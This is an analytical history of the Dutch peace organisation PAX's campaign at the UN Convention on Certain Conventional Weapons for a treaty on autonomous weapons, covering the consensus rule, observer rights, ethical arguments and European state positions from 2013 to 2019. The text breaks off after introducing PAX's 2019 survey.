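# PAX's advocacy on autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

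## PAX and the forum in which it campaigns

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Its central demand is that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. Much of the campaign has taken place in Geneva, at meetings of the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. PAX has taken part in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons since they began in 2014. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they closed their latest conference still without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and agreed to keep talking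 until 2028.

### A peace movement with church roots

PAX grew out of two older organisations, Pax Christi and the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV, or Interchurch Peace Council). French citizens started Pax Christi, a movement with Catholic roots, in the final days of the Second World War, and its Dutch branch dates from 5 May 1948, according to PAX. Nine Dutch denominations founded IKV in 1966 to study questions of war and peace. In an internal paper, the Interchurch Peace Council (1972) traced its origin to a Pax Christi pamphlet which suggested that Dutch peace work should be shared among the churches. IKV's board still has seven member churches, and PAX's *Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV)* lists the Roman Catholic Church, the Protestant Church in the Netherlands and the Quakers among them.

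IKV, one of the two organisations that became PAX, campaigned for nuclear disarmament in the late 1970s under the slogan "Help rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with the Netherlands!" (reproduced in PAX's *Fighting together for peace*). According to PAX, the Dutch Pax Christi brought its peace programmes, staff and related finances into a partnership with IKV from 2006. The joint organisation worked as IKV Pax Christi until it took its present name on 29 January 2014, less than four months before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Its earlier papers carry the old name. When it announced the change, PAX (2014) promised a more critical role towards governments and businesses, citing its appeals to banks not to invest in cluster munitions as an example.

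PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its *Killer Robots*, and in 2013 it helped other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014) dates the founding to late 2012. The public launch followed in April 2013, which probably explains the difference. By May 2014 the coalition had 51 member organisations and a steering committee of nine. PAX sat on the committee as one of four national NGOs that work internationally, according to *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) by the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots and, according to PAX, has over 200 member organisations in more than 60 countries. It makes statements in Geneva on behalf of all its members, and PAX also addresses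 states in its own name.

Daan Kayser leads PAX's project on autonomous weapons. Miriam Struyk, Frank Slijper, Alice Beck and Roos Boer have also spoken or written for PAX on the subject.

PAX, a Dutch organisation in which Catholic and Protestant traditions meet, is separate from Pax Christi International, the worldwide Catholic movement, but the similar names can mislead readers of United Nations documents. The participant list in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) includes Pax Christi International under the campaign's delegation and has no entry for PAX, so it does not show whether anyone from PAX attended. PAX does appear under its own name elsewhere in the CCW's records, for instance among the statements collected under the United Nations' *President of the 16th Annual Conference of the HCP to Protocol V*.

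### Autonomy, critical functions and human control

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the target and fires. Human Rights Watch described a system closer to autonomy, the SGR-1, a Samsung sentry robot that South Korea placed on its border with North Korea. The robot's sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers judge whether the person detected is a threat and decide whether to shoot. If the robot fired without that human decision, it would be an autonomous weapon.

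PAX currently defines an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs. For a period after activation, the weapon can attack without anyone's direct approval, and the user does not know exactly where and when it will attack. This definition is broad, and PAX wants states to prohibit only fully autonomous weapons, which operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. In 2014, the campaign instead called for a pre-emptive ban on all weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention.

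Diplomats have found it hard to distinguish automation from autonomy. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, doubted that there was a clear line between them. It proposed focusing on a weapon's "critical functions", which it described as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. PAX uses the term only for selecting and attacking targets. This approach is practical because it raises no objection to a machine that flies, navigates or refuels itself, as long as a person controls the choice of target and the attack.

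PAX wants meaningful human control over those functions. The word "meaningful" matters because a person who approves targets proposed by a computer, without the time or information to judge them, has control in name only. How much control is enough, and at what stage, remains in dispute. In 2014 the United States pointed to a Defense Department policy that requires people to exercise an "appropriate" degree of judgment at every stage, from a weapon's development to its use. That wording gives more weight to decisions made long before an attack and leaves each state to decide what is appropriate.

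### How the convention works

The CCW's full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The convention is a framework of general provisions, and the actual bans and restrictions are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. For example, Varella and Acheson (2023) recorded in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that Singapore announced in 2023 that it had joined the convention along with Protocols I, III and IV. A treaty on autonomous weapons inside the CCW would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

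Campaigners cite the fourth protocol most readily. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded or used them, as the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out. The CCW can therefore act early. But autonomous weapons are harder to compare with blinding lasers because engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships or sentry guns. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one intended effect, and armies could give it up without changing much else. The parallel has also weakened over time. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* described autonomous weapons as already reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

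The convention's member states, called High Contracting Parties, normally meet every November. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting; the last three were in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Expert bodies do the detailed work between these meetings. For autonomous weapons, this has been the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the 2016 Review Conference created and which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group admits states outside the convention, international organisations and NGOs, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The calendar in Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* shows the usual order of meetings in a Review Conference year: a week of GGE talks in March, another at the turn of August and September, a preparatory committee a few days later and the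 Review Conference in November.

The GGE may do only what its mandate allows. States write that mandate at the annual meeting or the Review Conference, and much of their argument is over its verbs. The first mandate, in 2013, was to "discuss". In 2021 the Review Conference told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the task became to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). None of these is a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The GGE must also adopt its own report by consensus, so a state that dislikes the direction of the work can block it first in the group and again at the meeting that receives the report.

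### The consensus rule, step by step

A CCW decision starts as a draft from a state, a group of states or the chair. Delegations comment on it and the chair revises it, often in private, with square brackets around the words still in dispute. When the chair believes the text will pass, it goes to the full meeting, where the chair asks whether anyone objects. In one summary record (United Nations, 2011), the president announced that he would treat the draft as adopted if he "heard no objections", and the next line reads "It was so decided."

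Silence therefore counts as agreement. States can settle minor matters without meeting. In 2022, for example, they named the GGE's chair through a written silence procedure, in which a nomination stands unless a state objects.

If a delegation objects, the chair cannot settle the matter by majority vote and must either redraft the text until the objector is satisfied or abandon it. Chairs more often redraft, which tends to move the text towards the position of whichever delegation is most willing to refuse. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, in the early hours of 21 November 2026, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate".

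The rule also covers the procedural steps before any substantive debate. The agenda of the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* listed the election of a chair, the adoption of the agenda and the confirmation of the rules of procedure before the general exchange of views. A state can withhold consent at any of these points to seek concessions.

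Little of this is in the written rules. The rules of procedure for the annual conferences on mines, *Règlement intérieur des conférences annuelles des Hautes Parties contractantes au Protocole II* (United Nations, 2013), provide only that the conference takes its decisions in line with established practice under the convention. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that this practice began as an aspiration and has become a requirement, which rewards states for withholding agreement. Løvold (2026) quotes this argument in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* and adds that many other international forums let a majority settle procedural disputes.

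A majority can act only through Article 8 of the convention, which lets one or more states propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees (65 or more, according to Stop Killer Robots), a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. The coalition recommended this route in August 2026 in case consensus failed. The conference would start negotiations, but states would still have to agree on a text.

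PAX blames the CCW's consensus rule for the lack of results. It says most states want new regulation, but a small minority has used the rule to obstruct it. This view later led PAX to argue for a treaty outside the CCW.

### What an NGO may do in the room

NGOs attend the CCW as observers, as do international organisations and states outside the convention. Under the rules for the mines conferences, NGOs may attend public meetings at their own expense, receive documents on request and submit papers on matters within their competence. The secretariat passes these papers to all delegations. NGOs may also address the full meeting if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Under the same rules, subsidiary bodies meet in private.

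States make the decisions. An NGO such as PAX cannot vote, block a consensus or table a text for adoption, so it needs a government to propose any wording it wants in a decision. All ten working papers listed in the GGE's 2022 report came from states or groups of states. PAX therefore depends on persuasion. It can make statements, circulate reports, brief delegations and hold side events, which are meetings that run alongside the official programme. In May 2014 the campaign announced a side event for every day of the talks.

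Russia has tried to narrow even this role. At the November 2023 annual meeting, it insisted that observers speak only in informal mode. At least 22 states defended the existing practice, according to Varella and Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which is a member of the campaign. The states could not agree to confirm the rules, so the whole meeting took place informally. On the last day, observers had to leave the room, and states settled the GGE's new mandate without them.

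A year later Russia set out exact terms, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Each NGO would be allowed to attend and submit papers, but could make only one informal statement, in a "nonpoliticized manner", after states had finished every substantive item. Austria replied that states already had points of order for dealing with political speeches, and Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily. The meeting again went ahead informally, and several NGOs spoke. Russia repeated its terms in a working paper that the United Nations (2025) circulated. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as Varella (2025) noted in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*.

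By November 2026, the dispute over observer rights had stopped other business. Two annual CCW conferences ended without an agenda after Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and that a complaint from any state halt the entire segment. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Løvold identifies the European Union as the real target because it had used its observer seat to condemn the war against Ukraine, but the terms would also have applied to NGOs. On 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference over the same issue, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). PAX's chance to speak therefore depends on consensus, which PAX wants states to stop using as an excuse.

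Some limits on observers have come from the GGE's Dutch chair rather than Russia. Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026) records that the chair consulted observers separately from the parties, most recently online in January 2026. Observers could comment on the draft but did not hear states argue over it. Human Rights Watch had objected to this separation in 2024.

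### How the subject reached the CCW

The United Nations first considered autonomous weapons as a human rights issue. In May 2013 the Human Rights Council debated a UN expert's report on "lethal autonomous robots", and in October many governments spoke on the subject for the first time at the General Assembly. On 15 November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to take up the subject. They instructed the chair to convene an informal meeting of experts in 2014 to "discuss the questions" that the new technologies raised. The CCW's term for the weapons is "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

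The campaign welcomed the decision, though it said it would support urgent action in any forum. The CCW was attractive because its members include all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as Israel and South Korea, which Human Rights Watch counted among the major players in developing such weapons. A ban that these states accepted would bind the armies most likely to build the weapons, but under the consensus rule any one of them could block it.

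The decision of November 2013 committed states only to four days of talks, with no draft to consider and no promise of a second meeting, so no government opposed it.

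## 2014 to 2016: the ethical case and the request for formal talks

PAX published its arguments before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons opened on 13 May 2014. *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014) set out eight objections to fully autonomous weapons, those with little or no meaningful human control. PAX presented the report on 26 February at the campaign's annual conference in London, according to PAX's *Stop killer robots while we still can*. *Deadly Decisions* recommended a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, and a moratorium until states had negotiated the ban. It also recommended that each state develop a national policy and help define "meaningful human control".

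### The eight objections

1. Killing by machine is unethical in itself, because no person decides on the target or the attack.
2. Governments would go to war more easily. A state that risks only hardware has no dead soldiers or traumatised veterans to explain to voters, and parliament would have less reason to object.
3. The weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants. Insurgents often hide among civilians, so telling them apart requires an understanding of context and intention.
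4. They could not judge proportionality, which means weighing expected harm to civilians against the expected military gain. That judgement changes with each situation and fits no formula.
5. Nobody would answer for unlawful killings. Punishing a machine is pointless, no programmer knows the whole of the code, the manufacturer can warn buyers of the limits, and no commander directly instructs the weapon.
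6. Secrecy would increase, because no soldiers would return with accounts of what happened and states could easily deny an attack.
7. The weapons would terrify and anger local people, and could drive weaker opponents to attack civilians in the state that used them.
8. The technology would spread to other states and to armed groups. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had estimated that such a weapon could cost as little as £250.

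Some of these objections had better support than others. The evidence on fear and secrecy came largely from American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. People controlled those drones, so the harm did not depend on autonomy, although autonomy might make it worse. On proliferation, Ekelhof and Struyk conceded that armed groups could not build sophisticated autonomous weapons and would more likely have crude ones, such as a sentry gun that fires at anyone who comes near.

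### Why PAX put ethics first

Miriam Struyk delivered PAX's statement at the opening session in Geneva. She told delegates that for PAX the issue was "first and foremost an ethical one" (Slijper, 2014, *Killer robots to remain science fiction?*). She developed the argument on 15 May at the lunchtime side event on ethics that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) organised.

Struyk (2014) argued in *Side event Killer Robots at CCW* that a decision to kill requires a moral agent, someone able to reflect, because fixed rules cannot settle in advance what is right in war. A machine can only apply the criteria in its program, so in her view letting it decide violates the dignity of the people it attacks and of the soldiers and civilians on whose behalf it kills. Obeying the law would not remove this objection, because the law sets only a minimum. Soldiers can do less than it permits, and they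 can refuse an order on moral grounds, for example an order to kill their own citizens. Struyk concluded that states should not develop these weapons even if the weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, which she believed they never could.

*Deadly Decisions* took up a question from Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013. Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if they saved lives on average. If it was, he wrote, no other consideration could justify their use.

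Ekelhof and Struyk also tried to give the ethical objection legal force through the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" apply where no specific rule does. They argued that pursuing a weapon should count as a violation of international law if citizens disapproved of it strongly enough. They cited a survey in which most American respondents opposed the weapons and the shocked reactions PAX met when it spoke about them, which is weak evidence for a claim about the public conscience worldwide.

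The United States rejected this reading of the clause at the May meeting, arguing that the law would then change whenever public opinion did. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause effective in dealing with rapid changes in technology. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) records the exchange.

### The case for machines that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued the opposing case in a debate with Sharkey on the first day. According to Wareham, who coordinated the campaign and so was not neutral, Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that robots could be faster and smarter and, with proper development, could save civilian lives by behaving more ethically than soldiers. Before the meeting, he told the BBC that he supported a moratorium until robots could comply with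 humanitarian law, but not a ban "at this time", as quoted in The Next Web's *Experts will debate 'killer robots' at the UN in Geneva* (2014).

Two lawyers supported parts of this argument. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva expected computers to learn to tell civilians from combatants one day, and pointed out that they would not commit rape. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University warned that a pre-emptive ban might have moral drawbacks of its own. If they were right, a ban could lead to the deaths of civilians whom a machine would have spared.

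PAX disputed the prediction. In a note on Arkin's work, Ekelhof and Struyk quoted Sharkey's view that better sensors would not be enough because machines would still lack common sense and awareness of the battlefield. They also denied that removing emotion would make war more humane, because a commander can send out a machine in anger and emotions can restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Their example of such restraint was soldiers who desert when the state orders them to kill civilians, as in Syria.

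Nobody could settle this dispute with evidence in 2014, because the machines did not exist. The example of the deserters shows that compassion sometimes prevents killing, but not how often it does so compared with how often fear and revenge cause killing. PAX's ethical objection does not depend on that comparison, so PAX would have to prefer a human soldier even where a machine would kill fewer civilians. Struyk said that the issue was not about "striking a balance between military gain and civilian harm". This position is consistent, but it will convince only those who already think that death by a machine's decision is wrong in itself.

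Arkin and PAX could both support a moratorium, but Arkin would have lifted it if autonomous weapons proved able to bring humanitarian benefits, while PAX wanted a permanent treaty to replace it.

Five of the 87 countries at the meeting called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. American officials considered talk of a ban "premature", according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible advantages. Support for meaningful human control was much wider, though states could endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it required. Wareham noted that only India and the United States seemed hesitant about it.

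### The interfaith declaration

PAX also took the ethical argument to religious leaders. By the time of the side event it had begun collecting signatures for an interfaith letter, which it launched at the CCW with Pax Christi International on 13 November 2014. According to PAX (2014), more than 70 religious leaders and organisations had signed, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu. PAX's list of signatories from May 2015 also includes the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, a Buddhist monk in Geneva and a rabbi in The Hague. A year later PAX put the number of religious leaders at 160.

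PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* describes robotic warfare as "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". Most of its other arguments are practical and come from *Deadly Decisions*, such as the danger to civilians and the lack of accountability. The signatories asked all governments to join the international debate and work towards a ban. Their support gave PAX some evidence that people other than arms control specialists shared the moral objection, though it did not answer Arkin's argument.

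The parties to the CCW were meeting that week to decide whether the talks should continue. PAX asked for a stronger mandate than the one for 2014, but its announcement did not specify what that mandate should be. The campaign as a whole had already recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). States instead held a second informal meeting in April 2015, where they still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

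### The Dutch report and the "wider loop"

PAX faced a more detailed challenge at home. In April 2015 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked for advice from two official bodies, the AIV (a council on international affairs) and the CAVV (a committee of specialists in public international law). Their joint committee consulted four experts, including Struyk. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), appeared in October with a subtitle that PAX could welcome, "The Need for Meaningful Human Control".

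The advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". Under their definition, a person must first have decided to deploy the weapon, knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. They named the Israeli Harpy as one of the few weapons already in use that fitted this description. The Harpy is an unmanned aircraft that searches a set area for enemy radar installations and attacks those that meet its criteria. Its operator knows what type of target it will attack, but not which one.

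The advisers distinguished two "loops" to decide whether people control such a weapon. The narrow loop covers only selecting and attacking a particular target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set the objective, choose the weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and decide to launch. AIV and CAVV placed meaningful human control in the wider loop. On this view, a commander who launches a Harpy after a proper assessment can have meaningful control of it, even though nobody approves the individual attack.

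This standard required an informed decision, enough knowledge of the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and realistic testing and training. An operator who only pressed a button when it lit up would not meet it. The advisers also accepted that control weakens when a weapon operates for longer, over a larger area or in places that change quickly. But they rejected PAX's claim of an accountability gap, arguing that responsibility would shift to the commander who decided to deploy the weapon. They saw no need for new law on human control, and thought weapons outside even the wider loop were unlikely to appear within the next few decades.

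PAX (2015) called this "the loop as loophole". It objected that the advisers had placed control so early that no meaningful control remained over selection and attack, the two functions that mattered most to PAX. It also criticised their focus on the Netherlands, which gave little attention to proliferation and armed groups, and their advice to revisit the matter in five years. National weapons reviews did not reassure PAX either, because cluster munitions had passed such reviews.

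PAX's complaint that the definition was unusual and too broad is only partly convincing. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC also defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and attack targets. The unusual element was the wider loop, which let the advisers call a weapon autonomous and still judge it to be under meaningful human control.

The government adopted the advice on 4 March 2016. In a policy brief the following month, PAX asked how broad the limits programmed into a weapon might be. Could it search for targets in one street or a whole country, and for an hour or a month? Would "all men over 16" be an acceptable description of a target? Even good limits could become outdated after launch, for example if a tank drove into a populated area, civilians fled towards the target, or enemy troops surrendered when nobody could call off the attack.

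Members of parliament put this criticism to the ministers, whose answers of 30 May are in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), a record of written questions in the Dutch lower house. The ministers replied that the critical phase of selecting and attacking targets could in principle be autonomous if people had enough control before and after it. They said that a commander who foresaw dangerous changes in the situation should not launch the weapon, and that lawful uses would be very limited with current technology. They rejected fully autonomous weapons without human control, but considered a moratorium technically and politically unfeasible.

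Their answer deals with changes that a commander can foresee, so it does not help the surrendering soldiers in PAX's example if their surrender comes as a surprise. The dispute was therefore about whether a careful judgement before launch can replace control during the attack, and PAX held that it never could. The 2015 advice remained the main basis of Dutch policy until the government asked for the update that became AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021).

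### From a formal group to a protocol

In Geneva, PAX's requests became more specific. On 12 November 2015 Struyk told the annual meeting of the parties that the CCW should move "from norm-building into norm-setting". PAX (2015) asked for an open-ended GGE to do more substantive work in 2016, particularly on keeping meaningful human control over weapons with autonomy in their critical functions. The statement did not ask for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the proposal for a GGE did not get enough support, as the Dutch ministers later told parliament, and states held a third informal meeting instead.

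Struyk spoke at the meeting of experts on 11 April 2016. The statement's heading refers to a meeting of High Contracting Parties, but the Associated Press' *New report calls for ban on 'killer robots' amid UN meeting* (2016) confirms that the experts were meeting on that date. PAX still welcomed the talks, "but not indefinitely". Struyk warned that a long process would not match the urgency of the problem. PAX (2016) now wanted a GGE that could begin formal negotiations on a new CCW protocol in 2017, and it wanted new international law prohibiting the weapons. It also asked states to affirm that people must keep meaningful control over selecting and attacking targets, and told them it disagreed with the Dutch definitions.

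According to the Dutch ministers, nearly all states at the meeting supported recommending a GGE to the Review Conference in December, and only China and Russia openly expressed reservations. Negotiations had far less support. The ministers named 12 countries that wanted additional restrictions, among them Mexico, Pakistan and Chile. They said the large majority of the CCW's 121 parties at the time, including the Netherlands, wanted the group only to discuss the subject. PAX would therefore probably have lost even if the CCW had decided by majority vote instead of consensus.

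In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) dates the start of formal discussion to that conference. PAX got the formal group it had requested in November 2015, but not the negotiating mandate it had sought in April. The GGE would first meet in 2017, when PAX had wanted states to start negotiating a protocol.

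## 2017 to 2019: European positions and the states that blocked progress

The GGE met for only one week in 2017, because a shortage of money forced states to cancel the session planned for August. PAX spent the year collecting and comparing European governments' statements on autonomous weapons. It did the same in 2018 and 2019, hoping that these governments would press for rules together once they saw how much they agreed.

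### What governments meant by autonomy

*Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) covered 33 states: the 28 then in the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the Holy See. It drew on public statements, working papers and national policies up to August 2017, and on ministries' replies to written questions. PAX launched it together with *Where to Draw the Line*, a survey of weapons that were becoming more autonomous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017) announced the reports on 13 November, the day the GGE opened.

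Kayser and Denk found that governments were using the same words for very different machines. Some meant fixed defensive systems already in service. Others meant weapons that choose individual targets by criteria programmed before deployment, such as the Harpy. A few meant self-learning machines beyond anyone's control, which did not exist. The United Kingdom defined autonomy so narrowly that it could say such weapons "do not, and may never, exist". France's definition required a total absence of human supervision and of any link to the chain of command. Definitions this narrow let a government condemn autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy.

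Only the Holy See called for a ban. Germany, Austria and Croatia were open to new rules of some kind, while France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom thought existing law was enough. Kayser and Denk asked every state to say which functions people must control, at what stage, and how to make that control meaningful.

The report's summary claims that all European states see the need for human control, but its annex does not fully support this. The annex records no clear position for Cyprus, and for Estonia it records only support for creating the GGE. Most of the European states that had explained their views mentioned human control in some form, usually as "meaningful human control".

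### The two proposals of 2018

The GGE met for a week in April 2018 and another in August, and by the end states had two concrete proposals to consider.

France and Germany wanted a legally non-binding political declaration, which they had first recommended in November 2017. States would affirm that international law applies in full and that people remain accountable, make the final decision to use lethal force, and keep "sufficient" control over their weapons. Sufficient control included understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how the two would interact. The declaration's sponsors presented it as a compromise that would send a political signal and leave time for further talks, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Germany also wanted a common position with France, which would not support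 a full ban, according to *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an article from the European think tank ECFR.

In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the annual meeting of the parties to task a GGE with negotiating a treaty that would oblige states to keep the critical functions under meaningful human control. The title of their proposal, as listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, closely follows that of a 2006 proposal to negotiate on cluster munitions in the CCW. Austria had also co-sponsored the 2006 proposal, whose text Human Rights Watch reproduces. States never agreed a ban on cluster munitions in the CCW, but eventually did so elsewhere.

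*New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) reported that most states that spoke in August wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the United States and Russia said they would reject a mandate to do so. Australia, Israel and South Korea also thought it too early for concrete measures.

*Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck 2018) updated the survey of European positions using statements made at the two GGE sessions. Of the 19 European states that had spoken, it counted 11 as supporters of a political declaration. Only Austria, the Holy See and Liechtenstein held that only a treaty would be enough, and Liechtenstein had said so at the UN General Assembly, not in the GGE. Slovenia suggested a new protocol as one possibility.

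The figure of 11 is uncertain. Kayser and Beck did not list the supporters, and their country entries describe statements by 20 states, one more than their total. Several governments expressed only polite interest in the idea. Sweden called it "interesting and worth pursuing", and the United Kingdom was "receptive to further discussions". Supporters also disagreed about its purpose. Bulgaria and Luxembourg saw it as a first step, while France thought a treaty neither realistic nor desirable. The survey does show that PAX's own region was among the harder places to win support for a treaty.

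PAX attributed this to European states having advanced armed forces and not wanting to limit their options, while also having a tradition of defending humanitarian law. Kayser and Beck appealed to these states' self-interest, arguing that the technology would spread, so any military advantage would be temporary, and that an arms race was likely without a treaty.

### A Swedish missile as a test case

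Sweden objected on practical grounds to the demand that autonomous weapons remain under control "at all times". It told the GGE that its RBS15 anti-ship missile did not meet that standard and that nobody had raised humanitarian concerns about such weapons. It added that submarines avoid constant communication with their base because the enemy might detect them.

Suppose a crew fires a missile of this kind at an enemy warship and has no further contact with the missile. During the flight, a ferry sails into the area where the missile will search for its target.

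If the decision to deploy is enough, the crew exercised control before launch, when they identified the warship, checked for civilian shipping and judged that the missile could distinguish between the two. The attack stays under human control even if the ferry's arrival surprises them, and Sweden can keep its missile. But the same reasoning could cover a drone that searches a city for hours for a certain type of vehicle. Its commander may have decided just as carefully while knowing much less about what the drone would encounter. Human control would then depend on how tightly people limit the search in time and area.

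If people must control each attack, somebody has to be able to check the target or call the missile off until shortly before impact. That makes the missile less likely to hit the ferry. It also requires a communications link, which an enemy may jam or trace, and a submarine might have to reveal its position to keep the link open. A missile without such a link would not meet the requirement, nor would other weapons that had been in service for years. Sweden complained that some definitions put weapons like these "in the same basket as 'Terminators'".

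Several governments wanted to avoid the problem by leaving existing weapons out of the talks, but PAX disagreed. Kayser and Beck argued that old and new weapons should meet the same standard, because manufacturers keep adding autonomy to systems already in service. Finland also thought separate standards would be problematic. PAX did not expect a single standard to outlaw all existing weapons. Judging from public information, it thought that limits on time, area and type of target kept the existing systems under meaningful human control, and that these systems could help states work out what such control requires. It reached no conclusion about the RBS15 itself.

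This is a reasonable answer, but it fits poorly with PAX's earlier criticism of the Dutch government. In 2016 PAX had said that careful judgement before launch could not replace control during the attack. Limits on time and area are also set before launch, so once PAX accepted them as a form of control, its disagreement with the Dutch became partly a matter of degree. PAX did not name a maximum duration or area.

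### PAX in Geneva in 2018

PAX also took part in the campaign's side events. On 9 April, the GGE's opening day, Miriam Struyk moderated a discussion about definitions. According to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018), Richard Moyes of the NGO Article 36 said the term "autonomous weapons" can mean either a broad category in which some weapons are unacceptable, or only the unacceptable part of a broader category. A call to ban "autonomous weapons" makes sense under the narrow meaning but would cover many more weapons under the broad one. Another speaker, Johan H. Andersen, chair of the ethics council for Norway's government pension fund, thought investors might set policy before the CCW agreed on one.

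The annual meeting of the parties opened on 21 November. At lunchtime, Daan Kayser spoke at a side event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had advertised in *European views on the call to ban killer robots* (2018). PAX used the event to launch *Crunch Time* and promote a recent European Parliament resolution in favour of negotiating a ban. The resolution had passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems*.

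Struyk addressed the states the same day. The headings of both surviving versions of the statement place it at the GGE in November 2018, but that must be a mistake, because the Group of Governmental Experts (2018) reported meeting only in April and August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) lists PAX as the last speaker in the general debate on 21 November, and one version of the text mentions the campaign's side event "today".

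Both versions begin with incendiary weapons, which PAX wanted the CCW to restrict more tightly. In both, PAX welcomed the year's progress on autonomous weapons but accused "a small number of states" of blocking it. PAX told delegates that only a legally binding instrument would deal with all its concerns. In the version with the side event, PAX also thanked the states that had made concrete proposals. In the other, it warned that less time for talks and a mandate without concrete outcomes would be in "strong and painful contrast" to public demands.

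The meeting ended at 11:55 p.m. on Friday 23 November with a decision to continue the GGE under its existing mandate, an outcome close to what PAX had feared. Russia alone had cut the time for 2019 from ten days to seven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018). Russia also blocked a separate agenda item on incendiary weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Standing Firm Against Incendiary Weapons*, 2019). "We cannot continue talking forever," Kayser said in PAX's response.

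PAX's complaint that a small minority of states blocked progress was accurate about the number of meeting days and, by PAX's own account, about the wish to work towards a concrete result. It was less accurate about a treaty. France called treaty negotiations premature, Sweden and Estonia were unconvinced, and Ireland thought it somewhat early to start, although it saw merit in a binding text. Even if Russia and the United States had withdrawn their objections, the proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile would still have needed the consent of France, Sweden, Estonia and Ireland.

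### Converging on the words

PAX published its third survey, *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019), a year later. It relied on statements from the GGE's March session, because delegates in August had mostly commented on a draft report. Twenty European states spoke in March.

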